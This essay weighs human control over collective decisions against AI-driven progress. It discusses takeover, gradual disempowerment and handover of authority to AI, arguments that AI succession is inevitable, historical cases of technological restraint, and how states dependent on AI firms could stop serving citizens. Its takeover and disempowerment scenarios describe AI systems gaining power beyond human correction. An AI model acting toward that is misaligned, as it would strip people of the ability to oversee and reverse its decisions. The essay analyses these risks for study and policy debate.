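# Human Control over the World versus Technological Progress

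## What is being traded against what?

Human control over the world is the ability of people, acting through their institutions, to set collective goals, reach them, and correct or reverse decisions that turn out badly. Technological progress is growth in what a civilization can do, including its scientific knowledge, medicine and economic output. The two often rise together, since vaccines and electricity let a society pursue aims it could not pursue otherwise. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change this. If machines come to do most of the research and production, and eventually much of the governing, a civilization could grow far more capable while its people decide less and less of what it does. The debate is over whether people should accept that, or keep authority over collective decisions even if it means slower or lesser progress.

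In "Would You Press This Button?" (October 18, 2026), New York Times columnist Ezra Klein turned the question into a thought experiment. According to the summary in *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026), the button makes you richer than ever and brings new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In exchange, something else advances so far beyond you that you barely understand the world you live in, and you can't regain the control you have ceded. That something is China in the parable and AI in reality.

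Klein leans towards leaving the button alone, partly out of a belief that control is inseparable from comprehension. Klein's father is a mathematician, and OpenAI's systems solved the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Klein admits to never having understood that mathematics, or how an MRI scanner works, but until now some human being always did. In Klein's view, humans would no longer control a world whose scientific frontier no person could reach. Klein also draws on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's argument that people want recognition and struggle as well as comfort, and says AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity."

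Fondacaro, who writes from a background in law and psychology, replies to Klein that control comes from institutions rather than from understanding the technology. Societies govern MRI scanners through regulation, licensing, liability and professional norms, not by understanding the physics. Most people have always lived among machines and decisions they could not follow, and their sense of autonomy depends on whether they have a real voice at work, in health care and in public institutions. The loss Klein describes falls mainly on the few whose identity rests on working at the forefront of knowledge. Even they may gain something. A study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players over 71 years found that human play improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived, and that players began to try moves nobody had made before.

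The point about institutions is sound, and it is why the definition of human control above mentions them. But it is a weaker answer to the case that troubles Klein most, in which no human understands the most advanced knowledge. A regulator who cannot follow the physics of a scanner can hire someone who can. If no such person exists, the regulator has to judge the machine by its results or ask another machine. Judging by results works well in Go because the rules are fixed and every game ends with a winner. Economic policy has no such clear measure of success, and the results of a bad constitution may appear long after anyone could undo it.

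Klein also stipulates that pressing the button means losing control, whereas Fondacaro mostly disputes that the loss is necessary. Whether this kind of progress requires giving up control is a separate question from whether the progress would be worth it if it did.

### What control is, and whose it is

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who write about losing control to AI seldom say what they would be losing. They usually mean the operators' ability to constrain what the AI does. The paper starts instead from what people want to be able to do. It defines control as the ability to "set and get goals", meaning that a person or group can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and then reliably reach them.

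Each clause rules something out. Someone who wins the lottery once does not control the lottery, because the result is not reliable. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. A person who reliably receives good things that somebody else picked does not have control either, because they did not choose the outcome.

Four conditions have to hold for a person or group to be in control on this account:

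- It can set goals and re-set them later.
- It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It has enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings throw at it. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, calls this requisite variety.
- The goals of its parts fit the goals of the whole.

The rescue of the ozone layer met these conditions on a global scale. Humanity sensed that the layer was thinning, decided to ban the CFC gases responsible, and carried out the ban, after which the layer began to recover. Control in this sense is possible without command over every detail, just as a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing any single sheep. It is also compatible with some failures, since people miss trains and governments lose elections all the time. Chin and colleagues care most about whether a failure is recoverable, and for the same reason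 human control has to include the power to correct and reverse decisions.

Control always belongs to somebody, and it works differently at different scales. An individual sets goals within one mind. A state or company has to keep people with their own aims working toward roughly the same goals. Humanity as a whole has no central authority and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from markets, culture and argument among billions of people, and it comes closest to choosing them deliberately through agreements such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals or a climate treaty.

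One group can gain control at another's expense, as when a government uses AI to tighten its grip on its citizens. But the total amount of control is not fixed, and everyone can lose some at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to large language models in late 2025, so a single fault could hit a great many firms on the same day. The phrase "humans stay in control" is therefore ambiguous, because a dictator with obedient machines is human, yet nearly everyone else under such a regime has lost the ability to set collective goals. In this trade-off, human control means control by people at large.

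### What progress offers, and what it puts at risk

The other side of the trade is faster technological progress. According to *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), AI could speed up science by making scientists more productive, freeing other workers to become scientists, and raising economic growth so that more money goes into research. It could also automate the scientific process itself, from generating ideas to running experiments. Clarke and Whittlestone expect automation to have the most dramatic effects, because software is easy to copy and runs at all hours.

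They also distinguish breakthroughs that AI would merely bring forward, because human scientists would have got there eventually, from those that may be practically out of reach for unaided humans. Biologists had struggled for years to predict how proteins fold, because the space of hypotheses was too large for them to search, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 made breakthrough progress. A society that holds back on AI would get the first kind of discovery later, which can still do great harm if the discovery would have stopped a pandemic, and would go without the second kind for as long as it holds back.

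The far end of this line is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Whether people would benefit from one depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its makers or humanity intend. Those intentions can differ, so a system can match its makers' intentions perfectly and still serve nobody else.

The worst outcomes fall under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Clarke and Whittlestone give examples of both kinds. Faster biotechnology could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens with little expertise, and AI could help a totalitarian regime last for an extremely long time. The second example is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that can no longer be changed. A locked-in regime falls under existential risk, but it is also a permanent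 loss of control. Because these two are usually listed as separate downsides of progress, adding them up counts such a regime twice.

### Takeover, gradual disempowerment and handover

People could lose control to AI in at least three ways. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against human wishes. Most writing on AI and loss of control has concerned such scenarios. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. In a handover, people deliberately give AI systems final authority over high-stakes collective decisions.

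The differences matter because each case calls for a different defence. Against a takeover, people need aligned systems and good security. A handover is a proposal that people can debate and vote down. Gradual disempowerment involves no single decision to debate, since every step may look sensible to whoever takes it. By Fondacaro's account, Klein uses the term "gradual disempowerment" for the danger that the button represents. But pressing a button is a single choice with a known tradeoff, which makes it much more like a handover. If Klein is right about how control would be lost, people will never face such a choice.

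People can also lose control without a machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence and journals flooded with low-quality submissions. These institutions become less able to do their work, even though no AI system is in charge of anything.

Handover is also easy to confuse with the much more ordinary practice of task delegation, in which an AI system carries out a bounded job from start to finish while people keep the power to change or end the arrangement. A self-driving car, for example, does all the driving, from sensing the road to deciding what to do and turning the wheel. But people give up no authority beyond the ride. The passenger chose the destination and can end the trip, and a transport regulator can take the car off the road.

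Whether people have handed control to an AI system depends on who has the last word on important collective decisions and whether people can take the job back, not on how capable the system is or how much it does. Suppose the system drafts every bill in a legislature, forecasts its effects and recommends how to vote. As long as members can amend the bill, reject it, or repeal it next year, they have delegated a task, though a very large one. They would have handed over control if the system's vote were final and no human body could overrule or dismiss it, even if the system did far less of the work.

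Formal titles are a poor guide to who has control. Albania has appointed an AI chatbot, Diella, as a government minister, which Chin and colleagues describe as a case of AI taking over decision-making "at least on paper". But if the government can dismiss Diella like any other minister, it has only delegated decisions. Conversely, a parliament might keep all its legal powers but lose control in practice, approving whatever an AI system proposes because no member can assess the proposals and no staff member remembers how to write a law.

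The power to take a job back therefore depends partly on practical conditions, and it can gradually weaken. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It shrank its workforce, found that it had gone too far, and was able to start hiring again because there were still people to hire.

Skills can fade surprisingly fast. Chin and colleagues describe randomised trials in which researchers gave some participants an AI assistant and then withdrew it without warning. Those participants then solved 57% of fraction problems correctly, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A short experiment on fractions is weak evidence about a civil service, but it suggests how a reversible arrangement might become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should, which is one way delegation can lead to gradual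 disempowerment. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations treat AI systems like employees, promoting them slowly and staying able to demote or fire them.

### When the trade-off is real

Much technological progress doesn't reduce human control at all. Hardly anyone can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people are better at lighting fires than ever because they can buy matches. AlphaFold gave medical researchers a new ability without taking any away. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI in general to be like this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species, and they regard AI as a tool that people can and should control. If they are right, there is very little trade-off between control and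 progress. But their view is partly a forecast, and it depends on AI remaining a tool that people use for their own purposes.

Some losses of control bring no technological progress. In the Netherlands between 2013 and 2019, AI systems that flagged "high-risk" applicants for benefits discriminated against certain groups, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Those families lost a good deal of control over their lives. Cases like this call for better administration and are not evidence that people must choose between control and progress.

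An unaligned superintelligence could destroy both human control and the benefits of progress. It might make remarkable discoveries, but people would have no say in how it used them and no assurance of sharing in the benefits. Someone who cared only about cures and wealth, and not at all about self-government, would therefore have as much reason as anyone to refuse it. The prospect of an AI catastrophe dominates discussion of the subject, but by itself it is an argument for safety, which both sides want, rather than for valuing control over progress.

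The remaining hard case is an AI that holds final authority and governs well. It would be aligned, keep the peace, cure diseases and manage the economy better than any cabinet. People would get what they would have chosen, or something better.

People would not control their prosperity under the definition that Chin and colleagues use, because they would prosper whatever they did. If they came to want something that the system rated as unwise, they could not make the system comply. This loss of control would matter a great deal to someone who thinks that governing oneself is part of a good life, but not to someone who values control purely as a means to good results.

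The journalist Kelsey Piper has described a related unease in an essay that Hanania (2026) quotes, with some irritation, in *Humans Were Never in Control*. She criticises a future in which economic output rises a hundredfold or even a thousandfold but most people still have little to look forward to.

The hard case arises only if the transfer of control is permanent. If people could dismiss the well-governing system whenever they liked, they would only have delegated control, and the loss Klein describes would not occur. Defenders of a permanent transfer therefore have to explain why good government should require it, and how anyone could know beforehand that the system would go on governing well.

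### Earlier statements of the problem

The hard case is also older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a well-known English novelist, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler proposed, at least half in jest, that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people were creating their own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expected the machines to need people and look after them, and he thought domesticated humans would probably be better off than wild ones. He nonetheless ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

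In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the problem a technical form in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in Science. He argued against the belief that a machine can never surpass its maker, citing a checkers program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. His main worry was speed, because people may be able to understand a machine's actions in principle but still understand them too late to intervene. They must then be sure before starting the machine that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want. This is an early statement of what is now called the alignment problem, and it rests on the point that people have to get more right in advance when they can interfere less afterwards.

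Five years later the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, looked at the same prospect with more hope. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that human survival depended on building it early, so he saw progress as necessary for safety. His argument also depended on the machine being docile, but the essay gives little attention to that condition.

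Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in April 2000. He considered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them. He also took seriously the idea that people could drift into such dependence on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge to do so. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon its biological weapons. Relinquishment can work only if people can decide which technologies come into the world, and Butler had already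 doubted that they could.

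## Have humans ever controlled the course of technology?

Several writers today share Butler's doubt. Hanania's "Humans Were Never in Control", published in November 2026 and subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible", responds to Piper's claim that people ought to be able to use powerful AI to build a world they are eager to live in. If humans were never in control, Piper wants something from AI that no earlier generation got from the steam engine or the computer. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), took the same position in an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024).

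The claim that humans have never controlled technology could mean that no person or institution steers technology as a whole, which hardly anyone disputes. It could also mean that people cannot affect which technologies they get, or when, or on what terms, however they organise themselves. Only this stronger claim would eliminate the trade-off between control and progress, because it implies that people have no control to give up.

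### Ellul and Winner

The idea that technology follows its own logic is older than modern AI. In *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient for its purpose, including assembly lines, advertising and military staff work. Ellul thought technique had become autonomous. Once one method measurably outperforms the rest, people have no real choice, since a firm or an army that keeps the slower method loses to those that switch. New methods also cause problems, such as traffic and pollution, which call for further techniques to manage them. In his view, nobody plans the result, which builds up from thousands of small improvements by people who never meet.

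In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner tried to explain why machines so often seem to have a will of their own, though he did not think they do. One of his answers was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. A large system such as an electricity utility or a space agency begins by serving some public purpose, but later it comes to influence its regulators and looks for new missions to keep it in business.

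Neither Ellul nor Winner supports the strong claim that humans have never controlled technology. Ellul thought that custom and religion had limited technique in earlier societies, so on his account modern people lost control that earlier people had. He also wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people saw the danger and resolved to change course. Winner later described people as sleepwalking through technological change, but he wanted societies to debate new technologies as seriously as new laws, which would be pointless if people had no influence over technology.

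### Sutton's four steps

Sutton gives a more explicit argument in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
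4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. (He also thinks people should be proud of it, which is a separate claim.)

The premise that there is no world government is true today, but the argument needs a stronger one, that humanity cannot agree to limit this particular technology. Countries agreed to ban CFCs without a world government. Sutton is also not neutral on this point. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety", so the lack of a world authority is partly something he wants to preserve.

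The two premises about research are forecasts. There is decent evidence that human ability is not a natural limit. Patel cites AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned without any human games and beat AlphaGo every time. But "eventually" could mean ten years or a thousand, and anyone deciding what to do about AI mostly needs to know when. Whether researchers stop also depends partly on what societies allow, so this part of the argument relies on the premise that societies can't agree.

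Sutton presents the claim that intelligence brings power as clear and certain, but it is an assumption about how power works, and his own remarks count against it. He says, correctly, that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. But the people who do control them hold offices and give orders that others are willing to obey. They did not get there by being the most intelligent. The usual evidence for Sutton's claim is the position of humans among the animals, but humans design AI and provide the laws and power supply it depends on, and chimpanzees never did this for humans.

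A defender of Sutton can reply that a superintelligence would outclass people by far more than a professor outclasses a president, and that owners who let such systems act freely would beat owners who kept interrupting them. I think this is the best version of the argument, though it depends more on competition than on intelligence.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is less definite than it sounds. Gaining power does not mean gaining all of it, and augmented humans might keep governing themselves through much the same institutions. Patel accepted every step but still wanted to know what kind of change was coming, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, which he would have no reason to say if they could not affect it.

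### The economic version

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) centre their argument in *The future of AI is already written* on competition. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs there. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival at the bottom.

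The essay gives two kinds of evidence. First, inventors who had never heard of each other have often reached the same result at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Second, a technology can follow soon after it becomes possible. The essay estimates that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

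The other evidence comes from societies that developed apart. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, a hereditary nobility and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) had similarly inferred from simultaneous invention that if history could start again, the same inventions should arrive in much the same order.

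The essay then turns to AI. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room but still needs that person there, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to have this advantage in nearly every job. They therefore expect companies that refuse it to struggle and countries that refuse it to fall far behind.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no individual inventor matters very much. If Bell had never lived, people would still have had telephones. Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence about what societies can do, because the examples all come from technologies that people were trying to develop, and a technology nobody pursued has no rival inventors to count. People can be slow to pursue a technology even when the need for it is enormous. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that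 Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

The comparison with the Aztecs also shows that, even if two civilizations are heading toward the same technologies, one can reach them centuries before the other. The Aztecs had no iron tools, guns or ocean-going ships in 1519, and this difference helped to decide which of the two civilizations survived. Choices within a single region can cause delays of similar length. Printers in the Ottoman Empire did not produce books in Arabic type for Muslim readers until the 1720s, more than two and a half centuries after Gutenberg.

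In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies arrive first. The world is safer if defences against engineered pathogens arrive before the tools for making such pathogens, even if both were inevitable.

### Three cases of restraint

Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks the historical record contradicts the inevitability thesis. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and has slowed some very valuable ones out of concern for safety or ethics. Her list of examples is long and deliberately rough. Three of them show quite different kinds of restraint.

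Recombinant DNA is the example people cite most often. In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists under Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that would splice genes from one organism into another, including some that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with graded rules on containment. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Asilomar guidelines still prohibited some especially dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US government issued official guidelines in July 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. Elected officials also intervened that summer, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts,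 halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Berg's later judgement that 33 years of experiments had passed without reported harm to public health. The precautions may have worked, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous. We can't tell which from the safety record alone. Either way, scientists stopped, chose their conditions and resumed. They controlled how the technology arrived while always intending to use it.

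Restraint on editing the human germline has lasted much longer. Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. A Council of Europe treaty banned it in 1997, before anyone had a practical way to do it. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it feasible in the 2010s, and in 2015 the US Congress began to bar regulators from considering applications for clinical trials. When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos, scientists around the world condemned the work, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Grace wrote in 2022 that countries still barely pursued germline editing. She finds this notable because they had no explicit worldwide agreement to abstain, and a country that went ahead might gain a competitive edge.

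The twins show that restraint can fail in a single laboratory and still hold in general. But Barnett and colleagues argue that human cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of abstention doesn't prove much. Their argument applies equally well to embryo editing. I think it's right as far as it goes, since embryos edited by a government today would take twenty years to become adults.

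Regulation slowed nuclear power even though the technology was already in use and obviously useful. Rick Korzekwa describes this in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), drawing on case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Like most technologies, nuclear plants at first became cheaper as builders gained experience. From around 1970, regulators and public opposition reversed this trend in several countries. Safety oversight made plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011, after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply and safely, which reinforced the slowdown for half a century.

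Korzekwa believes that public support for the present safety rules is a grave mistake, and estimates that holding nuclear power back loses some countries tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives each year. Whether the choice was wise hardly matters to the question of control, because either way voters and regulators gave up something of great value for decades.

Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power is easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do nearly the same job. They prefer to test human control on technologies without substitutes, and their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them. They add that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption,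 but the software spread around the world within a few years.

### Would restraint work for AI?

AI resembles nuclear weapons and encryption more than cloning. It promises quick gains, and for many purposes nothing else will work as well. Investors can also keep much of the profit, which AI Impacts treats as the biggest reason to doubt that we can learn much about strong temptations from the older cases. Cheaper, cleaner electricity would have benefited everyone a little, so no single company had a reason to fight hard for it. By contrast, Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by early 2023.

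The taboo that held back geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, also took hold when very few scientists worked in the field, but AI has a large body of published research and many people whose careers depend on it. And an unlicensed reactor is hard to hide, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

Military history is slightly less discouraging than the Mechanize essay suggests. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues persuaded other scientists to withhold papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them, while trying to get the bomb first themselves. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars have drawn a lesson for AI from nuclear history,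 that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Governments failed to prevent nuclear weapons, but they did a good deal to contain them. The weapons did not spread the way many people had feared. Eighty years after Hiroshima only nine states have them, though many more could have built them.

Biological weapons, the precedent Joy relied on, are also a mixed case. After the United States renounced them in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. The cheating gave the Soviets no decisive advantage, but perhaps only because such weapons are of little use in war.

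AI also differs from ordinary weapons in a way that could make restraint easier. If an AI system might destroy its makers along with everybody else, being first is worth less. Grace shows this with a simple game between two sides. Building costs a side 1 unit. If only one side builds, it takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds at all, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose 10. The expected result for your side is then:

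| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each side loses less by building if the other builds, but does better to hold back if the other holds back. Neither is compelled to race as long as each trusts the other to wait. This changes with the risk. On Grace's numbers, building is the better choice whatever the other side does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and is never the better choice if the chance is above 90%.

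She made the numbers up, as she says, and human extinction would be far worse than a loss ten times the cost of building. But the model shows why "competition leaves no choice" can't be a general law. Whether competition leaves a choice depends on how dangerous the technology is and how dangerous the people in charge believe it to be. Those beliefs differ a good deal. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes President Trump telling a technology conference by phone in September that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax." A leader who believes that will race even if the true odds of disaster are high.

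Restraint would also have to be more complete for AI than it ever was for nuclear power. Korzekwa notes that two power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so regulators who miss a few violations can still prevent most of the harm. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, the same success rate would not be enough. However, the most advanced chips come from a small number of very complex factories, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on this to make monitoring feasible. This advantage would disappear if developers learned to train dangerous systems on a handful of chips.

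### What people can still lose

Barnett and colleagues grant that societies may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, and deny only that societies can forgo it altogether. This is a large concession, because people who wanted control over technology have mostly wanted a say in its timing and terms. Nobody decided that the telephone would be invented in the 1870s, but the US government was able to break up the national telephone monopoly in 1984 because telephone companies were still subject to the courts.

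Delay is also useful, even if it is temporary. A one-year delay gives eight billion people more time to find solutions, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in early 2020 when the coronavirus spread. Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any force, however small, as unlimited, so they count a temporary delay as no delay.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can reduce people's control over it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often described its development as unstoppable. William Dally, of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Richard Blumenthal, who favoured regulation, came to believe that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible. Rhodes, a former adviser to President Obama, sees the same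 pattern in 2026. AI companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both point to China. He calls this powerlessness an illusion. That may be too strong, since each is under pressure from the others. But they are describing a failure to coordinate, and people have sometimes overcome such failures.

Nobody steers technology as a whole, and history offers no clear case of humanity permanently giving up a technology with as much military and commercial value as AI seems likely to have. But people still have some control to lose. They can vote, go on strike, sue a company or move away, and they have used all of these to change how machines affect their lives. If control over technology has always been partial, people have more reason to keep what they have.

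Sutton seems to value that part too. He tells Patel that people's own lives and families are much easier to control than the fate of the universe, and that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people." But a succession that happens whatever people decide isn't voluntary, because no one can refuse it.

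## How could continued progress take control away from people?

Votes, strikes and lawsuits give people some influence over technology, partly because others need the people who use them. A strike hurts an employer who can't run the factory without its workers, and a government loses money if it drives its taxpayers abroad. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that if AI removed this need, people could permanently lose control of their civilization, even without an AI rebellion or a sudden leap in what AI can do. By October 2026 the idea had reached a mainstream audience through articles such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

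### Why institutions serve people

People keep large institutions working for them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotting a company or joining a union. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions cannot run without people.

They give the example of a cup of coffee, which anyone in a rich city can buy even though nobody is in charge of making it available. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they get paid, and customers can pay because they do useful work of their own. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and payments for labour have made up roughly 60% for over a century. Because people do most of the work and most of the buying, the economy has to produce much of what they want.

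States depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence was a major reason states became more responsive to their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they might refuse orders to shoot.

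Culture has depended on people too, because beliefs and customs spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruins its followers will eventually have few left. This dependence limits only the most destructive ideologies, and many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries.

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people fairly well, and that those which failed to meet basic human needs have tended to collapse. Their argument is compatible with a harsher view of institutions. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, describe markets and bureaucracies as vast systems that are regularly indifferent to individuals and sometimes harmful to them, and regard AI as another social technology of this broad kind. Even an indifferent system has to keep its workers alive and reasonably cooperative while it runs on human labour,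 but it would no longer have to if it ran on machines.

### How AI could remove the need for people

Earlier machines replaced workers but left people more complicated work. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person decides which calculations are worth doing. AI increasingly does both. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all cognitive work, displaced workers will have no harder job to move into. The rest of the argument depends on this premise.

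Employers would have several reasons to replace people with AI. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than a rival whose managers review every decision. A firm can also copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas an accountant takes years to train. The law also requires employers to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software.

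Expectations about a technology can have an effect even before it works. If students think machines will soon do a certain job, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will spend less on teaching it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines more necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people live well on investments or public payments but have less and less influence over the economy. Most economic activity might eventually go into running and expanding AI systems, for purposes that no human chose. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

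In the second outcome, people would lose control long before they went hungry. Kulveit and colleagues think this outcome could end in human extinction, and they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%. That figure is his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

People could lose influence even if they still owned the companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and many of them stayed wealthy for generations. But it shows that owning a lot at the start of a rapid change doesn't guarantee influence at the end. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, and the state may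 no longer have reason to protect people who contribute little besides their property.

### A state that lives on AI firms

Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year. At first, most of this comes from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. After AI takes over most jobs, nearly all of it comes from taxes on AI firms. The invented numbers below illustrate how the government would come to depend less on workers and more on AI firms.

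| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages and workers' spending | 80 | 10 |
| Revenue from companies | 20 | 90 |
| Loss if a tenth of workers' contribution disappears | 8 | 1 |
| Loss if companies paying a third of company tax leave | 7 | 30 |

People still have their legal rights, and elections take place as usual. But a strike that would once have caused a budget crisis now costs the government very little, while a few companies threatening to move abroad is an emergency. A new school used to partly pay for itself, because educated workers earned more and paid more tax. Now it is only an expense, and it competes for money with a power station that would attract another data centre.

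Ministers may build the school anyway, because they care about children or want to win the next election, but their other reasons for doing so have gone. Automation could then weaken the remaining checks on the government. If AI systems do most police and military work, fewer people can refuse an unjust order, and better surveillance lets the government stop a protest before it grows. If AI also drafts the laws, citizens may need its help to understand them.

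The change in the table would not by itself mean that people had lost control. If parliament could still raise taxes on AI firms and make them pay, it would still govern the country. People would have lost control if they repeatedly voted for higher taxes, the government did not impose them, and voters could not make it do so.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Its government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and needs everyone else less. The evidence that oil harms democracy is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals had not made them more authoritarian.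 Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

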